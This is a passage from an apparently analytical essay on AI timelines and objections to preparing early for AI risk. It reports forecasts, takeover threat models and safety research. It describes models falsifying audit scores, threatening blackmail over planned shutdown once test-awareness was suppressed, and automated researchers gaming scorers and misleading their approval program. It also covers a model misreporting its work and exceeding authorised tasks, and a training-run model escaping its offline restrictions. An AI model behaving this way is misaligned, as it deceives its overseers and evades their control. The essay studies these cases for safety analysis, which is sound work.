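| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, half by 2050 | No |
| Ord, March | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years | No |
| Sentinel, by April | Much better than the best human at everything cognitive | 2028 to 2050, median 2039 | Yes |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI"; first general AI system | August 2028; October 2032 | No |
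| Lifland and colleagues, August | Automated Coder | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% conditional chance of AGI before 2039 and a 75% conditional chance before 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives very roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The first two are close to the arrival chances in the worked example, so those chances were not unreasonable, though superhuman AI would come no sooner than AGI and perhaps much later. The panel's superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a conditional median of 2047.

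The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is progressing. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would take a human 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at AI Futures have changed their forecasts repeatedly. FutureSearch notes that he and Lifland moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August the medians were November 2027 and January 2030. The ranges around these medians are wide. Lifland's 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

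The dates from their simplest method are sensitive to its inputs. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a speed-up of 2. He also estimated that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. If it doubled every ten months, the date would slip to early 2030. The starting speed-up is uncertain too, since Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04.

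In November 2026 all the forecasters in the group concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The main reason was a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of progress that fast by November.

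One report about one company is limited evidence for such a large claim. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. A few days later, OpenAI released richer data about its own work and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

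### Christiano's three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano began his Hinton Lectures with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

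He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, but still considers it exceptionally high. He told the audience that any such figure is subjective, because there is no quantitative model behind it and no class of similar events to compare with.

These risk estimates can't be compared directly with the dates in the table, because AI could arrive without taking over. Christiano gave something closer to an arrival forecast on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the same month. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thought the risk of losing control in that year was nearer 10% than 1%. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing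 an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, possibly for a more demanding milestone.

Advances in mathematics had a good deal to do with his change of mind. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced a surge of mathematical advances in October that surpassed the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in AI research. He granted that AI research is messier and needs more computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention. His prediction rests on an analogy that could fail, most obviously because AI research is messier. Still, it is harder to dismiss than a bare possibility because the surge in mathematics has already happened, if he has described it correctly.

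### "Not soon" and "never"

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is the best-known informed sceptic. Alliancy, a French business magazine, reported in September 2026 that he regards large language models as "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, somebody has to invent a different method first, and we can't predict when by extrapolating from today's systems. That would undermine the forecasts for 2027, but it would affect those for the 2030s and 2040s much less. His doubt is mostly about timing, and jdinkla's list of published predictions gives his own estimate as "10+ years".

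LeCun is also among the critics who call estimates of extinction risk gut feelings, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Hinton has said the same of his own estimates, and Christiano has said nearly the same of his. They are right, but a confident estimate close to zero is also a gut feeling.

Few informed people now argue that AGI will never arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100 that AGI exists, and that includes cases where it arrives after 2100. Doubts about how dangerous AGI will be are far more common.

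Sceptics have also moved their forecasts earlier. Ord credits Helen Toner with observing that, before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years, which their proponents argued was soon enough to justify starting to prepare at once. People with long timelines saw no sign of AGI coming within 30 years. Now many people who defend long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reported that Metaculus then gave an even chance of AGI by 2041, which would be a rather cautious forecast today.

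"Within decades" is therefore easy to defend, since nearly every forecaster here gives a substantial chance of it. But the phrase now covers both next year and 2065, which call for different work. Suppose the chance of arrival in the worked example were still 40%, but 35 points of it fell in the first 15 years. Starting the 15-year programme now would then reduce the risk only from 4%, the figure for waiting, to 3.5% + 0.25% = 3.75%. A long programme is worth less if AI is likely to come sooner, and people then have a greater need for measures that work within months.

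Ord doesn't think this rules out slow projects. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, though he could not exclude its arrival in nine months. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at one in five, so the project keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi rejects plans that assume nothing decisive will happen in 2027 and plans that have no fallback if nothing does.

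## AI is built and trained by people

The most common objection to the alien arrival argument is that people build AI. Even someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years can reject the comparison on these grounds. Aliens would bring aims that humans had no part in forming, whereas companies train AI systems to be useful to their customers. The blogger Grace Kind argues in *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025) that people will have chances to shape AI that they would never get with an alien civilization.

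Kind still asks what would be frightening about an alien invasion, and answers partly by looking at how humans have treated other species. Aliens might ruin habitats while extracting resources, bring diseases, wipe people out through indifference or ignorance, or deliberately torture them. She thinks most of these outcomes are unlikely, especially torture, because genuinely foreign creatures would have little reason for it. But many of these harms could come from powerful newcomers who bear people no malice and simply don't care what happens to them. So her objection works only if human makers can make AI systems care about people.

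Matthew Barnett, who wants people to use far fewer analogies when arguing about AI, gives a longer list of differences. He expects AI systems to emerge within human society, where companies will deliberately shape them for roles that humans fill now. Because the systems learn from human data, he expects them to speak human languages and share many human concepts about the physical and social world. He also expects them to work alongside people and befriend hundreds of millions of them. He predicts that developers will inspect the systems and choose which to keep, customers will want systems they can trust, and regulation will increase as the effects of AI grow. In an early version of the list, Barnett concluded that the development of AI shares almost no relevant features with meeting aliens. He later labelled the list as a description of what he expects so that readers wouldn't take it as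 an argument, and added that plenty could still go wrong.

Several of these differences don't affect the reason for preparing. Russell's aliens also write good English, but that doesn't make their email more reassuring. Constant contact with AI systems is welcome if people can trust them, but otherwise it gives the systems more opportunities to do harm. The remaining differences mostly concern the systems' aims. If people can count on those aims, the case for preparing early loses its main support. The objection is that they can, for three reasons: makers can shape what AI systems want, systems that learn from humans will resemble them, and AI systems have owners who direct them.

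AI can resemble an alien even though people build it, because people can make a mind that doesn't work like theirs. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success without showing it how to succeed, can produce strategies that no human would have tried. A neural network can also misidentify an image after a change that a person would not notice. However, engineers can copy and edit every number in a neural network, whereas aliens would presumably not give people such access to their minds. How useful this access is depends on how well people understand the numbers.

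### How training forms aims

Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and show it a great deal of text. A training program measures how badly the network predicts each next word and repeatedly makes slight changes to the numbers to reduce the error. In later rounds, the program reinforces whatever produced answers that human raters or automatic tests scored highly. The developers choose the text, the tests and the scoring, but nobody chooses the resulting numbers or writes the system's aims line by line. Ajeya Cotra made this point when she objected to comparing AI with Google Maps.

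Developers therefore have to infer a system's aims mainly from its behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. A shop assistant who never steals may be honest, or may have seen the camera above the till. The owner can't tell which from the recordings, and won't find out until the camera breaks.

People who doubt that training reliably fixes aims often point to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Barnett asks why anyone should compare training with evolution rather than with what a person learns in a lifetime. He also objects to Cotra's suggestion that training AI is like raising a baby chimpanzee, which might tear your face off as an adult however well you treated it, because he thinks a golden retriever would be an equally valid comparison.

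The retriever shows that people can produce a friendly animal without understanding its brain. But breeders had many generations to do it, they could always overpower the dogs, and a bad-tempered dog could not hide its temper to pass a test. AI companies also test models and discard bad ones, so for now they have something like the breeders' advantages. Whether they keep those advantages depends partly on whether models behave differently during tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some evidence about this in July 2026.

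### Words a model doesn't write

Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude for concepts that the model could have mentioned, whether or not it did. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls their method the Jacobian lens. It calculates how a tiny change to the network's internal state partway through processing would alter the words the model goes on to produce. Averaging the results over a thousand prompts picks out patterns that make a given word more likely in general, not just in one sentence. Researchers can use the lens at any moment to list the words that Claude's internal state most disposes it to say.

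Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that Claude uses these patterns to work out answers as well as to prepare speech. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers eight. The pattern for "spider" becomes active along the way, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered six. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together, so the different calculations apparently all used one shared store.

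The researchers call the store a workspace, after a neuroscience theory about how the brain makes some information available to many of its systems at once. According to Anthropic, the workspace holds only a few dozen concepts at any moment, and over 90% of the network's activity happens outside it. When the researchers removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently but lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

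Nobody at Anthropic designed the workspace. It formed during training, presumably because it was useful, which shows how much developers leave to the training process. But once researchers had found it, they could examine the model's internal activity, which no government could do with an alien ambassador. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score during an audit, the pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false values. In another model, which colleagues had deliberately trained to sabotage code, researchers using the lens found "secretly" and "fraud" even when the model was answering ordinary requests.

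The researchers also changed the contents of the workspace through training. They trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions, not on how it did the task. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in evaluations, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace while it worked. Removing the patterns for these words undid most of the improvement.

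A more worrying result came from a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail in this test. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with being in a test, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail too. It had behaved well partly because it recognized the test, and in this case the researchers could deliberately suppress that recognition.

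These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, though Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, replicated some of them on another developer's model. The lens is also approximate. It can identify only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary, and Anthropic doesn't know what determines which concepts enter the workspace. A model could have aims that the lens misses, so finding nothing suspicious doesn't show that the model is safe.

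### Ten failures, 48 hours

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner released *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which measured how far makers can correct faults they already know about. They used AI systems to find training methods to mitigate ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

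For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the research literature, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The copies shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. They were not allowed to have the small model imitate a stronger one, and methods were disqualified if they clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

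The score is the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes, or (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before). A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap, since 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero overall.

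According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on another test that the automated researchers never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and held up in most of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The study also compared the machines with 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The humans' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, and Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Each human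 also had one attempt, while the automated result was the best of about 150. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

This is good but limited evidence for Kind's point. Once people can describe a fault and test for it, they can often reduce it quickly and cheaply. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the study's human participants. But the method depends on having good tests. When the automated researchers worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. Nobody has a test for a failure that nobody has noticed, or for one that is too rare to show up in weaker models but becomes dangerous in stronger ones. The study also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

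Most of the experiments used small models, but one came closer to what companies will eventually need, a weaker system that can align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive, though Sonnet 5 was working towards the same audit that produced the score. It was also only slightly weaker than the model it was aligning, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general capability, while people trying to align a superhuman system would face a much larger difference.

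The automated researchers sometimes cheated, so people need to check their work, just as a government would need to check the work of aliens it hired to help prepare for the arrival of others. A monitoring program and a follow-up review found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the system resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight, it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of these methods became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

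### The model OpenAI withheld

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not name the evaluations.

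Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off that may help explain this. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. But a system that keeps going past obstacles may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem, since correcting one alignment failure can make another worse. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, they had Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them.

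Barnett could fairly cite this episode in his favour, because developers inspected the model, found it inadequate and gave up a product they had announced for the following month, much as he expects them to. But OpenAI's newer model was worse than the older one at staying within its instructions, even though the company has plenty of money and a strong commercial reason to sell assistants that do so. The reports give no figures, so it is hard to judge how much worse, but they show that developers' influence over a system doesn't automatically grow with its abilities.

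That influence also takes work, and being able to shape the newcomers is a reason to start early, as it would be with alien infants raised by humans. Kind's point is therefore no argument against preparing unless companies will do enough of the work without any special effort. They have good reason to correct faults that customers notice, such as an assistant going beyond its instructions, but less reason to spend years on a fault that might appear only when a system has become too powerful to withdraw.

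The more reliable ordinary commercial training is, the more it would weaken the case for starting early. In the earlier worked example, being ready cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and starting early lowered the total risk by one percentage point. If commercial training halved both chances of catastrophe, starting early would lower the total risk by half a point. If it made both ten times smaller, starting early would lower the risk by a tenth of a point. Extra preparation would have no benefit only if AI makers were almost perfectly reliable, and corrections to known faults in small models cannot establish that they are.

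### Knowing people and resembling them

AI systems learn from books, conversations and code that people wrote, so we might expect them to think like people. Claude's workspace gives this some support, because it does part of what conscious access does in a human brain, though the researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. But similar ways of handling information are weak evidence of similar goals, since people who want very different things all reason in several steps.

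Louis Rosenberg draws the opposite conclusion from the human training data. In a November 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, he argues that an intelligence that emerges on Earth is far more dangerous than one that arrives from space, yet people fear it less. He calls this the "arrival-mind paradox". Aliens would have to learn what people are like, while AI will know people's motives and weaknesses from the moment it arrives. He writes that "we are training AI systems to know humans, not to be human". Companies already train systems to sense emotions, predict reactions and influence opinions.

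The distinction between knowing and being is sound. A fraudster may understand loneliness as well as a good nurse does. An AI that understands people will be better at getting what it wants from them, but that understanding doesn't determine its aims. To conclude that AI built by people is more dangerous than aliens, Rosenberg also has to assume that human training does little to improve its aims.

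Suppose there is a 20% chance that aliens' aims conflict badly with humanity's, and a 50% chance that they get their way if so. The chance of both is 10%. If AI's knowledge of people gives it a 90% chance of getting its way, it is more dangerous than the aliens unless training brings the chance of bad aims below about 11%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement between Rosenberg and Barnett. Human data makes AI more able to manipulate people and may also make it more inclined to treat them well, and the paradox holds only if the first effect is larger. AI's advantage over aliens in understanding people may also be brief, since visitors clever enough to cross interstellar space would probably learn about people fairly quickly.

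Rosenberg also ties the danger to sentience, by which he means both subjective experience and the ability to pursue a will of one's own. He expects sentient AI by 2040, from new designs rather than larger versions of today's language models, and wants to ban research toward it until people have a much better idea whether it can end well. But a system may pursue a goal against its users' wishes without feeling anything. For example, people could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was exceeding its instructions without deciding whether it was conscious.

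Robin Hanson, who compared early work on AI to planning for nuclear weapons in the year 1500, takes the idea of resemblance much further by, in effect, treating AI systems as humanity's descendants and asking whether they would be any worse than the human ones. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs this view in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Hanson disagrees with people who worry that future AI systems are more likely than future humans to commit murder, overthrow governments and violate property rights, or to fill the future with things of no value. He expects designers to make AI systems think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into human roles, and expects laws and social pressure to constrain them as they constrain people.

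Hanson adds that human values will change a great deal even without AI. They have changed dramatically since ancient Greece, and he thinks competition, chance and new technology drove this more than reasoning did. If humanity's distant descendants will have values that seem strange or even horrifying today, he argues, then fearing AI more than those descendants is just prejudice against outsiders. He says "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong as words for this prejudice.

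Carlsmith replies that some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes murdering people and is about to gain power, keeping your children away from him is not bigotry. He also thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for the resemblance. A system can fit into the human economy without having values like those of its human coworkers. And Hanson too readily assumes that the law will protect people when AI systems have most of the hard power. Courts and police protect tenants from a violent landlord, but they would be much less help if the landlord commanded the police.

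Carlsmith finds the argument about changing values more interesting, but thinks it supports a different conclusion. If people today would, on reflection, judge the future worthless because of future humans' values, that is a reason to try to influence those humans too. He is uncomfortable with this and credits Hanson with noticing the problem. People today are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix the values of later generations. But beings who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that nobody had prevented their creation, so such gratitude is a poor test. Carlsmith would instead ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad. On one traditional view they would be, because Aristotle would have condemned slavery if someone had explained why it was wrong.

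Hanson's argument about changing values implies that people can't count on even their own descendants' aims, which makes it harder to count on those of AI. He differs from those who want to prepare mainly in how much this bothers him. For anyone who shares his view, AI's human origin is a relevant difference from the alien case, because people willingly leave the world to their descendants and would not leave it to strangers. Even so, farmers who plan to leave the farm to their children usually spend years teaching them to run it, and don't expect the children to force them out before the handover.

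### Aliens with an owner

Companies own the AI systems they build, unlike the aliens in Russell's email, whom nobody owns. Russell has hesitantly compared creating AI to inviting a superior alien species to be humanity's slaves forever. If people could rely on the slaves to obey, they would not need to worry about what the slaves wanted.

Owning an AI system helps only to the extent that its owners can control it. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training, which should have been working offline, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's ability to stop the run counts in favour of ownership, but a system much more capable than people could do a great deal in two and a half hours, and it might not set off the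 alarm.

If owners solved this problem completely, Russell's aliens could add a line to their email promising to obey every order from one named government and ignore everyone else. People who believed the promise could stop wondering what the aliens want, but they would start wondering what that government wants and who will be running it in thirty years. Other countries would be unlikely to ignore the email, and many of the government's own citizens would be just as alarmed.

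Rulers normally depend on the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, clerks can leak documents and workers can strike, so even a dictator has to keep some of them content. A ruler with millions of tireless and obedient aliens would need far fewer people's consent. This would be dangerous even if the ruler were not wicked at the start, because the aliens would just as faithfully serve a successor or anyone who stole the means of commanding them.

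If the email named a company instead, its directors would at first answer to shareholders and courts. But courts depend on officers to enforce their judgments, and the company might soon have more power than those officers. A government that foresaw this would probably try to seize control of the aliens before they landed. That would protect the public from the company, but the public would again face the problem of a single government controlling the aliens.

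The aliens might also have many different owners. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay attributes to Hanson the view that AI systems won't naturally form a coalition against humanity, just as clever people have never united to defeat everyone else, because they have too little in common besides being clever. On this view, conflicts will probably be between groups that include both humans and AI systems. Another commenter replied that, unless many of the systems are reliably aligned, the result could look much the same to humans. Several owners would limit one another's power. But they might rush their aliens into service for fear of falling behind, and a war between two obedient armies could still destroy the cities they were fighting over.

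Laws for obedient aliens would have to specify which orders the aliens must refuse, even from their owner, and which orders need the consent of several people. Inspectors would need access to the orders, and governments would need treaties that made it less tempting to attack a rival before the rival's aliens arrived. It would still make sense to start early, because these arrangements take years to negotiate and an owner who already commands the aliens has little reason to accept them.

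Some alignment research would also be useful for obedient systems. Anthropic used the Jacobian lens to detect a hidden goal that its researchers had trained into a model. An independent inspector might use a similar tool to look for a secret loyalty to the model's owner, if the owner gave the inspector access and the tool could recognise such a loyalty.

Ownership therefore changes what people should prepare for, but not why they should prepare. Training on human data doesn't weaken the reason for preparing much either, unless someone shows that AI systems acquire people's concern for one another along with their knowledge. If people succeed in shaping AI systems' goals, the case for further alignment research weakens, but ownership becomes more dangerous. A would-be dictator can't fully rely on models that still exceed their instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, and better alignment would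 remove that obstacle.

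## AI arrives in stages

The aliens in Russell's email all land on the same day, whereas AI companies release one model after another, each usually somewhat more capable than the last. Many find this gradual arrival reassuring because they think people can deal with AI's problems as they come up and have little need to prepare decades ahead.

"Gradual" can mean at least three things. AI's abilities might grow in small steps, its use might spread slowly through the economy however fast its abilities grow, or its mistakes might show up while people can still correct them. Evidence for either of the first two doesn't establish the third, though people often assume it does. Even a slow change can cause harm before people have finished preparing for it.

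Only the claim about mistakes directly weakens the case for preparing early. If every serious failure happened first in a small and repairable form, people could leave most of the preparation until after those first failures, much as aviation rules change after crash investigations. Small steps and slow use weaken the case only if they make such failures more likely.

A staged version of Russell's email would announce that a party of alien scouts will land every year, each slightly cleverer than the one before, and that at some point nobody can predict, a party will be able to overrule humanity. People could interview the first scouts, test their promises and find out how they cheat. This would put humanity in a far better position than waiting for a fleet. An out-of-office reply would still be foolish, because the early landings only help if people study the scouts.

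The scouts are less helpful if they arrive faster than people can study them. Suppose it takes eight months to study a party properly. If one lands each year, people can finish studying each party before the next arrives. If one lands every four months, two more will have arrived by the time the study is done, so people will always be dealing with scouts they haven't finished studying. Early scouts may also behave well only because they are too weak to get away with behaving badly.

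### A normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will arrive slowly enough to manage in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They contrast their view with utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *AI Normal Technology*, 2025). They would therefore reject the comparison to aliens.

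In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the spread of their use. Narayanan's slides of the same title use language models as an example of a method and a code editor built on one as an example of a product. Some individuals then use the editor to make simple apps, and much later people's habits may change so much that everyone has software made just for them. Each stage has its own timescale. In fields where errors are dangerous, such as medical diagnosis, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit the speed of adoption.

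AI's arrival in stages gives a reason to expect correctable mistakes. A new system first does minor jobs for a few users, its failures come to light there, and people change the product or the rules before anyone puts it in charge of a power station, so nobody has to foresee the failures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Stephens quotes policies from the essay's outline that fit this picture: reducing uncertainty and making society resilient enough to absorb what goes wrong. Building resilience is also preparation, and some of it takes years, so Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Russell more about what to prepare than about whether to prepare.

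*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* was published in September 2025, partly because interest in the original essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. The guide calls this surge strange because the essay's thesis was never about one model, and it suggests that readers won over by the disappointment may have misunderstood the thesis. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would not refute it. The guide even calls its own worldview almost tautological, but defends stating it because it contradicts the superintelligence worldview, which seems obvious to the people who hold it. The thesis is therefore hard to test by looking at models, but its claim that AI use will spread slowly can be checked against data on who uses AI.

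*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies, let alone normal. The objection is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor could drop the word "normal" and keep most of their argument that matters here. They need the slow period to last long enough for people to find and correct the dangerous faults.

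A more serious difficulty is that their speed limits apply only to deployment. Hospital regulators don't control what a company does with an unreleased model on its own computers, and companies use their most capable models there first.

### Gaps that Grace found in 2022

Grace published her list of gaps in the usual case for AI risk three months before ChatGPT came out. Several of the gaps concern speed. She pointed out that a feedback loop in which AI helps make better AI can run at any rate. Technology has always helped improve technology without causing an explosion, so anyone who predicts one needs evidence that this loop is fast.

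She also doubted that one very clever system would get far alone. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in modern America, can get drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from his society. An AI twice as clever as any person would therefore get a somewhat larger share of the technology everyone uses, rather than invent technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest of them, working on it.

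On this view, the risk of AI takeover depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own ends. Grace thought that systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems equal to a million human civilizations probably could. She described one possible future in which AI does a tiny share of the world's thinking at first and takes several decades to do most of it. By then, people have long experience of stopping its attempts to gain power. She still considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

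At least one workplace has moved much faster than that. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI reported that daily AI agent activity per researcher had risen from half an eight-hour working day to 5.7 working days. By this count, the agents worked far more hours than the researchers did. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, and nearly all of it presumably went to tasks that people had set. But Grace's decades of minor AI presence now look unlikely in AI research, even if they turn out right for the rest of the economy.

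### Fast series and slow series

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle environments that humans can solve. OpenAI rates its own models by how dangerous they could be in cyberattacks and records how often its agents finish research tasks without help. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) provides the figures for American firms, and *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) provides those for agents and profits.

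| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |
| Best ARC-AGI-3 score, like for like | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| OpenAI's highest cyber rating | High (February 2026) | Critical (September 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents finish alone | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (autumn 2026) |
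| The same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| US firms using AI | 18% | 22% (eight months later) |
| Firms with revenue over $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Firms reporting any effect of AI on profits | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

The time horizon has roughly doubled every four months in recent years, or grown about eightfold a year. This growth is steady, but "slightly cleverer scouts each year" understates it. The measurement has serious limits. It is based on a 50% success rate, so a model still fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using, so the last figure in the first row is only a lower bound. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden answers. The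 result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. The models did poorly where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's attempt to measure such work.

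Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has hardly looked like small steps. The best score was 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March, about 30% in July with Claude Opus 5, and 62.7% in September with GPT-6 Astra. A test with a fixed range of difficulty can produce a jump like this even when the underlying ability grows smoothly, because many puzzles come within reach at about the same time. That explanation may not reassure people who have to deal with a system that can suddenly do a particular job. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software adapted to OpenAI's models. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model. In the analogy, scouts that people have already studied can become more capable without another ship landing. The foundation added that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence,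 since its closed puzzles lack the complexity of the real world.

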